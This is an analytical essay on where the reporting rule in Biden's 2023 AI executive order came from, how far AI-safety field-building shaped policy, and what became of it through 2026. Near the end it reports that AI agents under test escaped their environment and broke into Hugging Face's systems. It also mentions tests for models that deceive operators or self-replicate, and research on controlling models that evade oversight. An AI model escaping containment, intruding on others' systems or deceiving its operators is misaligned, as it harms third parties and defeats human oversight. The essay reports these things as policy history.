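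### The companies' voluntary commitments

The strongest alternative to RAND as the source of the reporting rule is the set of commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Covington lists them among the steps that led to the order.

The companies promised to test new models before release, internally and with outside experts. They agreed to pay particular attention to biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks with governments and each other. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those already on the market.

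Section 4.2 closely resembles this list. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, developers had to report any red-team results about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Alstott's testimony covers the first two subjects but not tools or self-replication. The commitments match this part of the rule better than anything RAND said in public, and officials apparently turned a promise to test into a duty to report the results.

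However, the commitments do not explain the compute threshold, the coverage of clusters or the legal force in the rest of section 4.2, because they included none of these. RAND's public proposals explain all three much better.

The AI safety community may have had some influence even where the commitments were the source. Anthropic was one of the seven companies that made them, and its founders had close ties to the community. Few people outside AI safety research worried in 2023 about models copying themselves. But company staff also drew on what they had learned from testing their own products, and the White House had its own reasons to ask about weapons and cyberattacks.

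### Plans that agencies already had

Federal agencies were working on AI rules before the order, though mostly with milder tools. In April 2023 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. The request drew 1,400 comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman*, an interview with a former adviser at the agency. Meyer (2023), in *The U.S. government would like to know what its A.I. rules should...*, contrasted this cautious request with the strict rules China published the same day.

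The NTIA's work fits Section 4.6 of the order better than it fits the reporting rule. That section told the agency's head to consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download. NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risks was a basis for the order's testing guidelines. Neither agency had publicly proposed using the Defense Production Act to make developers report.

The origin of the rules for cloud companies is much clearer. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed an order about foreign hackers who rent American computing power. Biden's message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, presented the cloud provisions of section 4.2 as further steps in the same national emergency. Alstott had also called for checks on customers who run very large computations, but officials already had a legal basis and a model for such checks that did not come from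 him, so they needed new advice only on how large a training run had to be before it was reported.

Section 4.2 therefore probably combined material from several sources. The table gives the best public match for each part.

| Part of section 4.2 | Best earlier match | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and clusters under the Defense Production Act | Matheny's statement of April 2023 | White House lawyers could have chosen the Act themselves |
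| The threshold of 10^26 operations | Alstott's testimony of September 2023 | It was an obvious number, and he may have known the draft |
| The threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models | None in RAND's testimony | RAND's unpublished advice may have included it |
| Subjects of the red-team reports | The companies' commitments of July 2023 | Company and White House staff may both have taken outside advice |
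| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Trump's order of January 2021 | The order did not deal with large training runs |

### Workers and civil rights

The order's principles on civil rights and labour are a useful comparison, because nobody claims that RAND or the AI safety community wrote them. On civil rights, Biden named three documents from his own administration to build on: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's framework and his February 2023 order on racial equity. The first two predate the surge of interest in extinction risk from AI.

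Biden called for worker training and collective bargaining, and opposed uses of AI that subject workers to undue surveillance or make their jobs worse. These were long-standing concerns of unions and of his party. The Mercatus Center, which disliked the order, thought fears about discrimination and lost jobs were among the main reasons for it.

None of Alstott's six recommendations concerns civil rights or labour. The order resembles RAND's advice mainly in section 4, the part in which RAND was most involved, according to Politico. This is what one would expect if the White House had asked different people to help with different parts. It also counts against Cruz's broader claim that a network of donors and companies designed the administration's AI policy.

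The order credits earlier government documents in its principle on civil rights, but section 4.2 credits no outside adviser. Presidents hardly ever name a think tank in an order, so the omission of RAND is no evidence that it played no part.

### Accounts since the order

In his letter, Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to identify everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024) also lists a request for a record of meetings. In much of the letter, Cruz accuses the administration of censorship, which is unrelated to section 4.2, but these were the right questions to ask because the answers could have shown who sent what to whom, and when. Cruz set a deadline of 27 September 2024, and RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

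Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, in March 2025 for *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Klein summed up Buchanan's position as having left everything voluntary and asked only for "a sharing of safety data". This understates section 4.2 of the order, which made the sharing compulsory for the largest models. Still, the summary suggests that people close to the policy saw the reporting rule as a small step. Klein was asking about how little the administration had demanded, so the exchange doesn't show who proposed the rule.

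The White House's drafts and emails could settle that, but by law the public can't request Biden's records until January 2030, and he can keep confidential advice closed for up to seven years after that.

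## Whether 2023 would have gone differently without the preparation

Even a complete record of who wrote section 4.2 would leave a harder question open, since someone else might have written much the same rule if RAND had not. Nobody can observe a 2023 without the earlier grants and institutes. But the view that it would have turned out the same depends on four premises, and there is some evidence about each:

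1. People would have paid as much attention to AI.
2. They would have taken the danger of extinction as seriously.
3. Governments would have acted about as soon.
4. Their rules would have had similar content.

Anyone who thinks the preparation made no difference to either attention or policy has to accept all four of these premises. If they give each premise an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, they should give the conclusion a chance of about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The other 59% includes differences too small for anyone to care about, so this does not show that the preparation was important.

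### Whether the attention would have come anyway

Public interest in AI would almost certainly have risen in 2023 without any field-building. It rose after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the books and institutes had been around for years without producing a similar rise. Even Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anton Korinek, who had reason to credit earlier research, wrote in a January 2024 Lawfare article, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, that ChatGPT had "caught the world off-guard".

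It is less certain that the risk of extinction would have drawn interest without the preparation. A participant in an online debate about this question suggested that ChatGPT could have persuaded officials that AI was helpful, safe and easy to control. With so little evidence to point to, company heads and respected academics might have refused to call AI an extinction risk in public, and Britain might have held a summit on innovation instead. This is plausible because most people's experience of ChatGPT was harmless, and because AI safety nonprofits had organised the year's two best-known warnings.

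The public already knew from films the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), an online discussion among people who follow the field, one contributor wrote that ordinary people found it obvious from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* that nobody should build a godlike AI. Another quoted the novelist Bruce Sterling's observation that decades of such stories had "scarcely slowed anybody down". Films could explain why the public was quick to worry about extinction, but not why officials took the worry seriously only in 2023. A better explanation for that is that scientists and executives were willing to voice the worry in public, and the alignment community had helped to bring them together.

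### Barnett's case that governments regulate by default

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), written two days after Biden signed the order, Epoch researcher Matthew Barnett argued in detail that governments would have acted anyway. He expected that if AI improves over years in full view of the public, people will become afraid and governments will respond as they have to other technologies. He objected to an assumption he found in many stories about AI catastrophe, that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. He thought this assumption made sense if a few people in a small laboratory might suddenly build a superintelligence, since nobody else would see it coming.

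Barnett's evidence was that governments had already started to act, with an executive order, a summit and a congressional hearing, although AI had so far had very little effect on the economy. He thought the timing was strong evidence that language models had prompted most of this, "rather than any special push from EAs" (effective altruists). In a later comment, he said he started from the assumption that governments generally regulate frightening new technologies, though not always thoughtfully. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible requirements to test the most powerful models for deception.

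Barnett concluded that advocates should worry less about getting regulation and more about getting it right. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties to stop piracy. The Act also made it illegal to break digital locks, even for lawful copying. This part of his argument is compatible with the preparation claim. If officials act by default but often badly, experts who are ready with better rules can still be valuable, mostly by changing what the rules contain.

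Barnett's main evidence is seriously flawed, though, because his list of signs that society was paying attention includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. The AI safety community organised both, so neither is evidence of what would have happened without that community. Several readers made a similar objection, including one who wrote that the year's policies did not "just happen".

Another reader raised the same problem with Barnett's forecast, which covers what governments will do, not what they would do without advocates. Barnett replied that forecasting what would happen without advocates had little value, because they would almost certainly intervene. That is a reasonable answer for someone planning what to do next, but it doesn't help establish what would have happened in 2023 without them.

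As a better test, Harrison Durland suggested that someone collect past cases in which politicians talked a lot about a danger and count how often they went on to act. Nobody in the discussion had such a count. The count would also need to separate presidents from legislatures, since Biden could sign an order alone while the Senate's forums led to no law.

Ulrik Horn offered some evidence for the other side, a ranking of think tanks on AI based on a survey of journalists, donors and policymakers. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute both ranked above Chatham House, a much older British institute, which suggests that some officials already respected the field's institutes. But Horn had not examined the method closely, and another reader was wary of the ranking because several little-known institutes had placed highly.

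### What the executive order might have looked like

One reader largely agreed with Barnett but made an exception for the United States. This reader thought "key provisions" of Biden's order showed the influence of people worried about existential risk, and that without their influence the order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Barnett endorsed only the reader's closing point, that there was plenty of appetite for regulation anyway and the task was to make it effective.

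According to *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Barnett did change his mind about the order itself after seeing the full text. From the White House's summary, he had thought it paid little attention to the issues that mattered. His reaction is evidence that the order's details reflect concerns he shared, but it doesn't show who got those concerns into the order.

The Blueprint is a reasonable guess at what the White House would have produced without the community, since the same administration published it less than two months before ChatGPT appeared. It deals mainly with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and is not legally binding.

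Much of the actual order fits that guess. Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* describes it as building on the Blueprint. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* calls the rules consequential but "not always groundbreaking", and notes that many agencies were already moving ahead with their own. The drafters also avoided the phrase "existential risk". Sarah Myers West, AI Now Institute's managing director, praised the White House in the institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI* for addressing labour, civil rights, privacy and competition.

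Other analysts thought the order broke with American habits. R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* called it "a potential sea change" in how the country treats digital technology. R Street favours free markets and opposed the order, so it had reason to exaggerate. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said that Biden had drawn on "the outer bounds of existing statutory authorities", which fairly describes his use of the Defense Production Act. Habit thus explains the reporting rule less well than it explains the rest of the order. The closest public match to the rule is Matheny's request of April 2023.

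### China, the European Union and Britain

If the AI safety community made a difference, governments it could influence should have behaved differently from those it could not. Few governments were regulating AI in 2023, and they differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot fully isolate the community's effect.

A reader of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* proposed China as a test case, because concern about extinction from AI was less influential there. China began regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022. In 2023 it adopted rules for generative AI that require developers to evaluate their training data and test their models' output. Another reader noted that the Chinese testing standard does not focus on catastrophic risks. A government can therefore require safety tests for chatbots for other reasons, and American officials might have adopted testing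 without the AI safety community's help.

China is an imperfect control. A Chinese white paper from 2018 had already called for regulating AI systems that might threaten people, and another from 2019 mentioned self-improving algorithms. Chinese officials could have taken such ideas from Western writing. The Chinese government also controls online speech and can impose rules without a contested vote, so its speed is a poor guide to what the US government would have done.

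The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few politicians were discussing extinction. This is strong evidence that Europe would have had a broad AI law without the events of 2023. It is weaker evidence about the law's final content, because negotiators added the duties for the largest models only in December 2023. By then ChatGPT had been released and the Future of Life Institute, a registered lobbyist in Brussels, had published its letter. Comparing the proposal with the finished law doesn't show which of these events caused the changes.

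Britain comes closest to a before-and-after test, because the same government changed its position within months. In its March 2023 white paper, it briefly dismissed existential risk as "high impact, low probability". By June, Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety.

In September, Politico Europe reported that many of the government's new advisers had ties to effective altruism. Donors linked to the movement had funded three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who was joining as a researcher, had received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had presented the July paper on regulating frontier models to the prime minister's advisers on AI.

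Most of these connections came too late to explain why Sunak changed his mind. He announced the summit before Hogarth took over the taskforce and before the July paper and the new partnerships. Haydn Belfield, whose 2020 paper had assessed the AI community's influence, told Politico that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years. He was "not sure we've gotten any better at it" and thought the world had simply got worse. A government spokesperson also disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy. In the same few months, GPT-4 and both open letters had come out and Sunak had met the heads of the leading companies, so we can't tell from the timing how much the community influenced him and how much these events did.

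The connections are better evidence about what Britain did next. The government first intended the taskforce to build the country's own AI capability, and the emphasis moved to safety when Hogarth arrived. A comment under Barnett's post quoted the plans of the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, which included tests for models that deceive their operators or copy themselves. The commenter pointed out that nobody had yet documented a model hiding its real goals, so everyday experience with chatbots would hardly have led officials to these tests.

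But Britain did not turn these concerns into binding rules. According to Reason (2023), Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI "completely" and then said his government would not "rush to regulate". Dragoș Tudorache, who was working on the AI Act in the European Parliament, thought it made no sense to acknowledge such a risk and do nothing about it.

The amount of regulation does not seem to have depended on how much influence the AI safety community had. China and the European Union regulated AI even though the community was involved little or late, while Britain welcomed its ideas and passed no AI law. The community's influence is easier to see in which dangers officials chose to study.

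### Two studies of the community

Academics have described how the AI safety community works, but these descriptions don't measure its influence. In *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024), a law professor at the University of Denver, studied lawyers and other legal advocates who try to reduce existential risk. He interviewed 53 people and observed the Legal Priorities Project from the inside. He found that these advocates use formal procedures to choose their goals and strategies, partly to counteract their own cognitive biases.

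Bliss also wrote that the movement had "already helped establish new legal mechanisms" on AI safety and existential risk. Interviews with advocates show how they think, but they are weak evidence for this claim because advocates rarely know what officials would have done without them. One interviewee recalled that lawmakers asked how they could think about such risks with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat", which suggests that lawmakers were often hard to persuade. Bliss dated the movement's entry into law and politics to "the past couple of years", which would mean that its legal work had barely begun when ChatGPT appeared.

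A paper on the epistemic culture of AI safety examines the wider community through four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It concludes that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single epistemic community. According to the paper, policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to this community for solutions, and money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund in 2022 had helped bring its ideas into the mainstream.

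The paper tries to explain how the community formed and keeps itself going, not what it changed. It defines an epistemic community by shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and does not require the recognised policy expertise that political scientists usually do, so a group could meet the definition even if no official listened to it. The Future Fund is also an unlikely cause of the change, because it had promised far less for AI safety than Open Philanthropy had already given.

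Neither study measures influence. A study might do so by comparing bills from congressional offices that hosted a fellow with bills from similar offices that wanted one but could not get one.

### Insiders who felt unprepared

Many people in the field thought it was unready in 2023, which counts against the claim that ten years of preparation had paid off. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts for a meeting of the movement's organisers that year. They wrote to 54 people and received 19 replies, 11 of them from people who worked at least partly on governance.

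Respondents said that AI governance needed concrete policy proposals and people with communication skills, strong networks and technical credentials. One complaint about the field was "the absence of workable plans". About five respondents thought the next few months were an especially good time to influence policy, and the coming British summit was one reason to hurry. The sample was small and consisted of people the Centre's staff already knew, and respondents did not vote on one another's suggestions. But they had no obvious reason to make their own field look unprepared.

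In the discussion about why the community was so unprepared, one researcher at an AI company said they had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people were persuaded. The sudden change in 2023 surprised the researcher, who wished the community had had more "huge asks" ready. Another contributor defended the lack of plans, arguing that nobody could have known which policies to ask for and that any plans would have gone out of date every couple of years.

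Another reason was a shortage of people. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute recalled discussing the hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in about 2019. The researcher expected it to escalate sharply once the public took AI risk seriously, and suggested that each side attend the other's conferences and explain its concerns in the other's language. Nobody had time to organise this, and the two groups quarrelled publicly in 2023. The researcher said the institute had dozens of such topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior employee's time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* warned that far fewer people worked on the technical problem than outsiders imagined.

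The field was partly unprepared by choice. Contributors to the discussion recalled that people around MIRI and LessWrong, an online forum for much of the field's debate, had resisted campaigns aimed at the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* later criticised the community for warning about AI before building a broad coalition.

Others thought the preparation had gone well. One contributor said 20 years of groundwork had helped lead scientists to sign the extinction statement, newspapers to publish sympathetic articles and the British government to provide money. Another, after about 18 months in Washington, knew 10 to 20 people fairly well who worked mainly on AI policy and had met perhaps 100 more. Most had started before 2022 and had ordinary jobs in government or at think tanks, and the contributor saw no sign that powerful groups were coordinating them.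 If this account is accurate, the community had a fair number of people in place but no shared plan.

Dan Hendrycks was better prepared than most. He wrote that in 2022 he came to expect a surge of interest, partly because well-connected people at a party had seemed anxious about AI. He moved much of his time from technical work to outreach, and held back a finished paper for months to release it after GPT-4. This helps explain how his new centre could organise the extinction statement so quickly. But Hendrycks began preparing only months before ChatGPT's release, so his example is stronger evidence for the value of good timing than for the value of a decade of field-building.

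Another post from mid-2023 urged the community to form relationships with the governments, journalists and academics who had just become interested in AI safety. Its author feared that the community was at the peak of its influence and would soon lose it to people with more conventional authority. The advice implies that many of these relationships did not yet exist.

Finished proposals were still scarce in 2025. That year, someone who had worked on the Center for AI Policy's model bill complained that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate, and listed 11 "orphaned" policies that nobody had worked out in enough detail. GovAI, for instance, had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity, but nobody had drafted a clause that a company could adopt.

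Drafting a bill had also raised questions that research papers tend to skip. Congressional staffers kept asking which department would run the proposed office, and staff at the Center for AI Policy learned from NIST that the agency did not want to enforce anything. The author wanted donors to move money from research to advocacy, which would have helped groups like the center. The three-to-one ratio may therefore be unreliable, but the claim that drafts were missing is easier to check.

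Most of these complaints are that the community fell short of its members' hopes, but its influence depended more on whether it was better prepared than anyone else. It clearly wasn't on discrimination and privacy, because the White House already had the Blueprint. But hardly anyone outside the community and the AI companies had a proposal for models that might escape human control, so even unfinished ideas could have been the best available.

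### The evidence for each part of the claim

The table separates what earlier work may have done to public attention from what it may have done to policy.

| Part of the claim | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work caused the rise in attention | Some officials and journalists already respected the field's institutes | The rise followed ChatGPT and surprised the largest funder | Very little |
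| It directed attention towards extinction | AI safety nonprofits organised both open letters, and Bengio had known the argument for years | Hinton could have reached his view alone, and the public knew the idea from films | Whether executives would have spoken out if nobody had asked them to sign |
| It made governments act | Britain changed its position while the community was pressing its case | The EU and China had started regulating before ChatGPT | Whether the White House would have gone beyond voluntary commitments |
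| It made them act sooner | Fellows and other experts were already in place or in training | ChatGPT set the timetable, and Congress passed no law | How long officials would have needed to find other advisers |
| It shaped what they did | Matheny's request resembles the reporting rule, and Britain's taskforce turned to safety under Hogarth | Company commitments and earlier government documents explain much of the order | What the White House's unpublished drafts contain |
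| Proposals were ready in advance | Researchers had written about computing power for five years | Insiders were still asking for concrete proposals in 2023 | Whether anyone else had better proposals on catastrophic risk |

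## How well the results lasted, and what the preparation cost

Biden's executive order, the main American result of 2023, lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement to report on large models. The British and American safety institutes have survived under new names, but only the British one has kept much influence.

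### The repeal of the executive order

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order is number 59 on the list, between an order about COVID-19 vaccination and one about sanctions in the West Bank. Trump gave diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" as his reasons and did not mention AI.

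The repeal is therefore hard to blame on anything the AI safety community did. Republicans objected to this order in particular, as Ted Cruz's letters show, so Trump might have revoked it even if he had spared others. But he is unlikely to have kept it even if its supporters had had better allies. Its main weakness was that it was an executive order, which Biden could issue and the next president could revoke without a vote in Congress.

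### The veto of SB 1047

A Democratic governor vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, while Biden was still president, so the change of administration cannot explain the bill's defeat. The bill would have required developers of large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported that it would have imposed a form of liability on developers and that OpenAI was among its opponents. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing only 16 months before the veto.

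Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and training compute, one of the ideas on which the field had done the most work. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

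However, Newsom accepted the field's main premise when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but imposed lighter duties, so the threshold was probably not the objection that decided his veto.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which backed SB 1047, promised in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to keep trying. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that other states would copy the bill or do something similar. New York has since passed its own law on frontier models.

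### The Paris summit and the renamed institutes

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, but the February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

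But Vance's French hosts had lost enthusiasm for AI safety before he arrived. Two months earlier, Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, that the French government seemed to have made interfering with safety efforts "a central priority".

Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would study serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and work with the Home Office on crime. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth remained chair. The new remit kept most of the subjects the AI safety community had pressed for, but excluded subjects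 that AI ethics researchers cared about.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He gave CAISI the new task of opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology, but CAISI kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In an advocacy group's response, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed this as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

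That was a fair reading for about a year. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. All five leading American developers had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, but no law gave it permanent standing or required anyone to act on its findings.

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI played only a small part when the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. By November it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its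 British counterpart's, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

Yet Trump also returned to the idea of examining models before release. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 told national security officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Biden's order, by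 contrast, set a public threshold and made reporting compulsory.

### Whether advocates asked for too much too early

Leicht, who worked at the AI policy think tank KIRA, thought the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". ChatGPT opened it before AI could do most of the harm that the proposed rules were meant to prevent, so advocates had to persuade officials with vivid accounts of future dangers. Those who had emphasised AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when later evidence suggested that existing models posed limited biological risks. Preventive rules are also hard to win support for because companies bear the costs immediately, while nobody sees the disasters that the rules prevent.

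He also thought that SB 1047's opponents had got to know one another while opposing it, so they would organise faster next time. He would have concentrated on the safety institutes, which met little resistance and could build up authority for the next opportunity. He conceded that this advice suits a world in which AI becomes dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way.

Leicht was right about the opposition, but CAISI's decline shows that institutes can be fragile too. His proposal included writing them into law, which Congress has not done. He doubted that comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 had become much more likely. California and New York have since passed narrower laws, but he may still prove right at the federal level. The biological warnings now look early rather than false, since Coefficient Giving noted in 2025 that GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" risk threshold for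 biological and chemical misuse.

After the Paris summit, Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* offered a more hopeful answer. She suggested that advocates make better arguments and look for policies that also genuinely serve other goals. A government that doubts AI could cause extinction may still want to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid. Advocates could also write blueprints for rules that are politically impossible now, to have them ready if an incident revives interest.

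Her last suggestion repeats the case for preparing in advance, but includes finished proposals as well as trained people. She thought interest might rise within months, perhaps because of a striking new capability or a well-publicised failure.

### The cost of depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has described how its dominance limits its grantees. It wrote in 2025 that a policy group's funding sources affect its influence, and that right-of-centre groups benefit from donors who are recognisably right-of-centre. Some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI were a poor fit for Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main source of money. This must have mattered more once Trump took office, when such groups would have had the best chance of being heard.

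Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want no single donor to supply more than half their income. Coefficient Giving also said it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. That figure may be generous, since Coefficient Giving was appealing for new donors, but it had no reason to exaggerate the limits of its own money.

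Dependence on one funder also makes it harder to find independent judges. Stan reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents in 2026, operates on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which reported on CAISI's decline, disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Neither fact shows that the work is biased, but critics can easily use both to question it.

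### The association with effective altruism

AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes the movement as "badly damaged" by the collapse of FTX in November 2022. The damage did not prevent the events of 2023, and British officials appointed advisers with ties to the movement less than a year after the collapse.

The association has since become more useful to opponents. AFP quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". It also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who called the organisations a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The FTX connection also still appears in headlines, such as *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), a post on a conservative blog.

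Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, clearly lost a government job because of his connections. The White House forced him out in April 2026, four days after he became head of CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Officials may have objected to Anthropic more than to effective altruism, though, because the company was then in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

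### The organised opposition

The industry's best-funded campaign group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that collects press reports, lists OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among its donors. The network raised $125 million in 2025. A marketing agency working for its advocacy arm offered influencers deals, such as $5,000 per TikTok video, to spread messages about the threat from Chinese AI.

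Other opponents focus on who funds AI safety. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that donors linked to Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The $5.9 billion is about 16 times the roughly $370 million that the main donors had put into AI safety by the end of 2022, and it probably includes a lot of spending on other causes, such as malaria.

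The funding network gave these opponents an argument, but they had a motive without it. Companies usually resist costly rules, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though it had once been a grantee. If the field had raised its money from many small donors, it would have been harder to attack, but Leading the Future would probably still exist.

The safety side has built its own campaign network, Public First, to which Anthropic gave $20 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the network's super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors. Critics had already complained about undisclosed funding in 2023, and these donations gave them a better example.

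Both networks spent heavily on the midterm elections of November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and ten of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, many of them in safe seats. It also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary, although Public First spent $15 million to support him.

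But the industry lost its largest bet of the general election, a Senate race in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge (2026) had already described its super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

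AI safety advocates can claim little credit for this backlash. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes it largely to anger over data centres, and few of the grants made before 2023 concerned data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won by appealing to the same unease.

Overall, the change of administration explains the repeal and most of CAISI's troubles. The field's own choices matter more for SB 1047, where Newsom objected to the threshold the field favoured, and for the shortage of conservative allies after 2024. The two causes overlap, since officials who distrust effective altruists may have treated CAISI worse for that reason. But Trump also revoked 77 other actions unconnected with the movement.

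### 2023 and 2026 compared

The state laws passed since 2024 drew partly on earlier work. Scott Wiener's two California bills, for example, relied on a measure of training compute that predates ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Pixel Envy, reported that nonprofits tied to effective altruism had championed some of the state policies. But the groups that advocated for SB 1047 were mostly young, and the Center for AI Safety was founded only in 2022.

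The incident that Whittlestone had anticipated came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood and METR, two nonprofits that had prepared earlier, published an investigation of the attack on 26 August. Redwood had worked for years on keeping control of models that try to evade it, and METR studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Few organisations outside the companies could have done such an investigation within weeks.

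Company employees were more prominent than they had been in 2023. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a public warning. About 1,300 people at the leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped with the letter, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety.

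The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, calls all this a premeditated effort. Its evidence shows that many of those involved had funders or earlier jobs in common, but not that they planned their response together. People who had worked on the problem for years would probably respond to such an incident even without coordination. The Stanford Review also makes mistakes, such as describing Jaan Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark.

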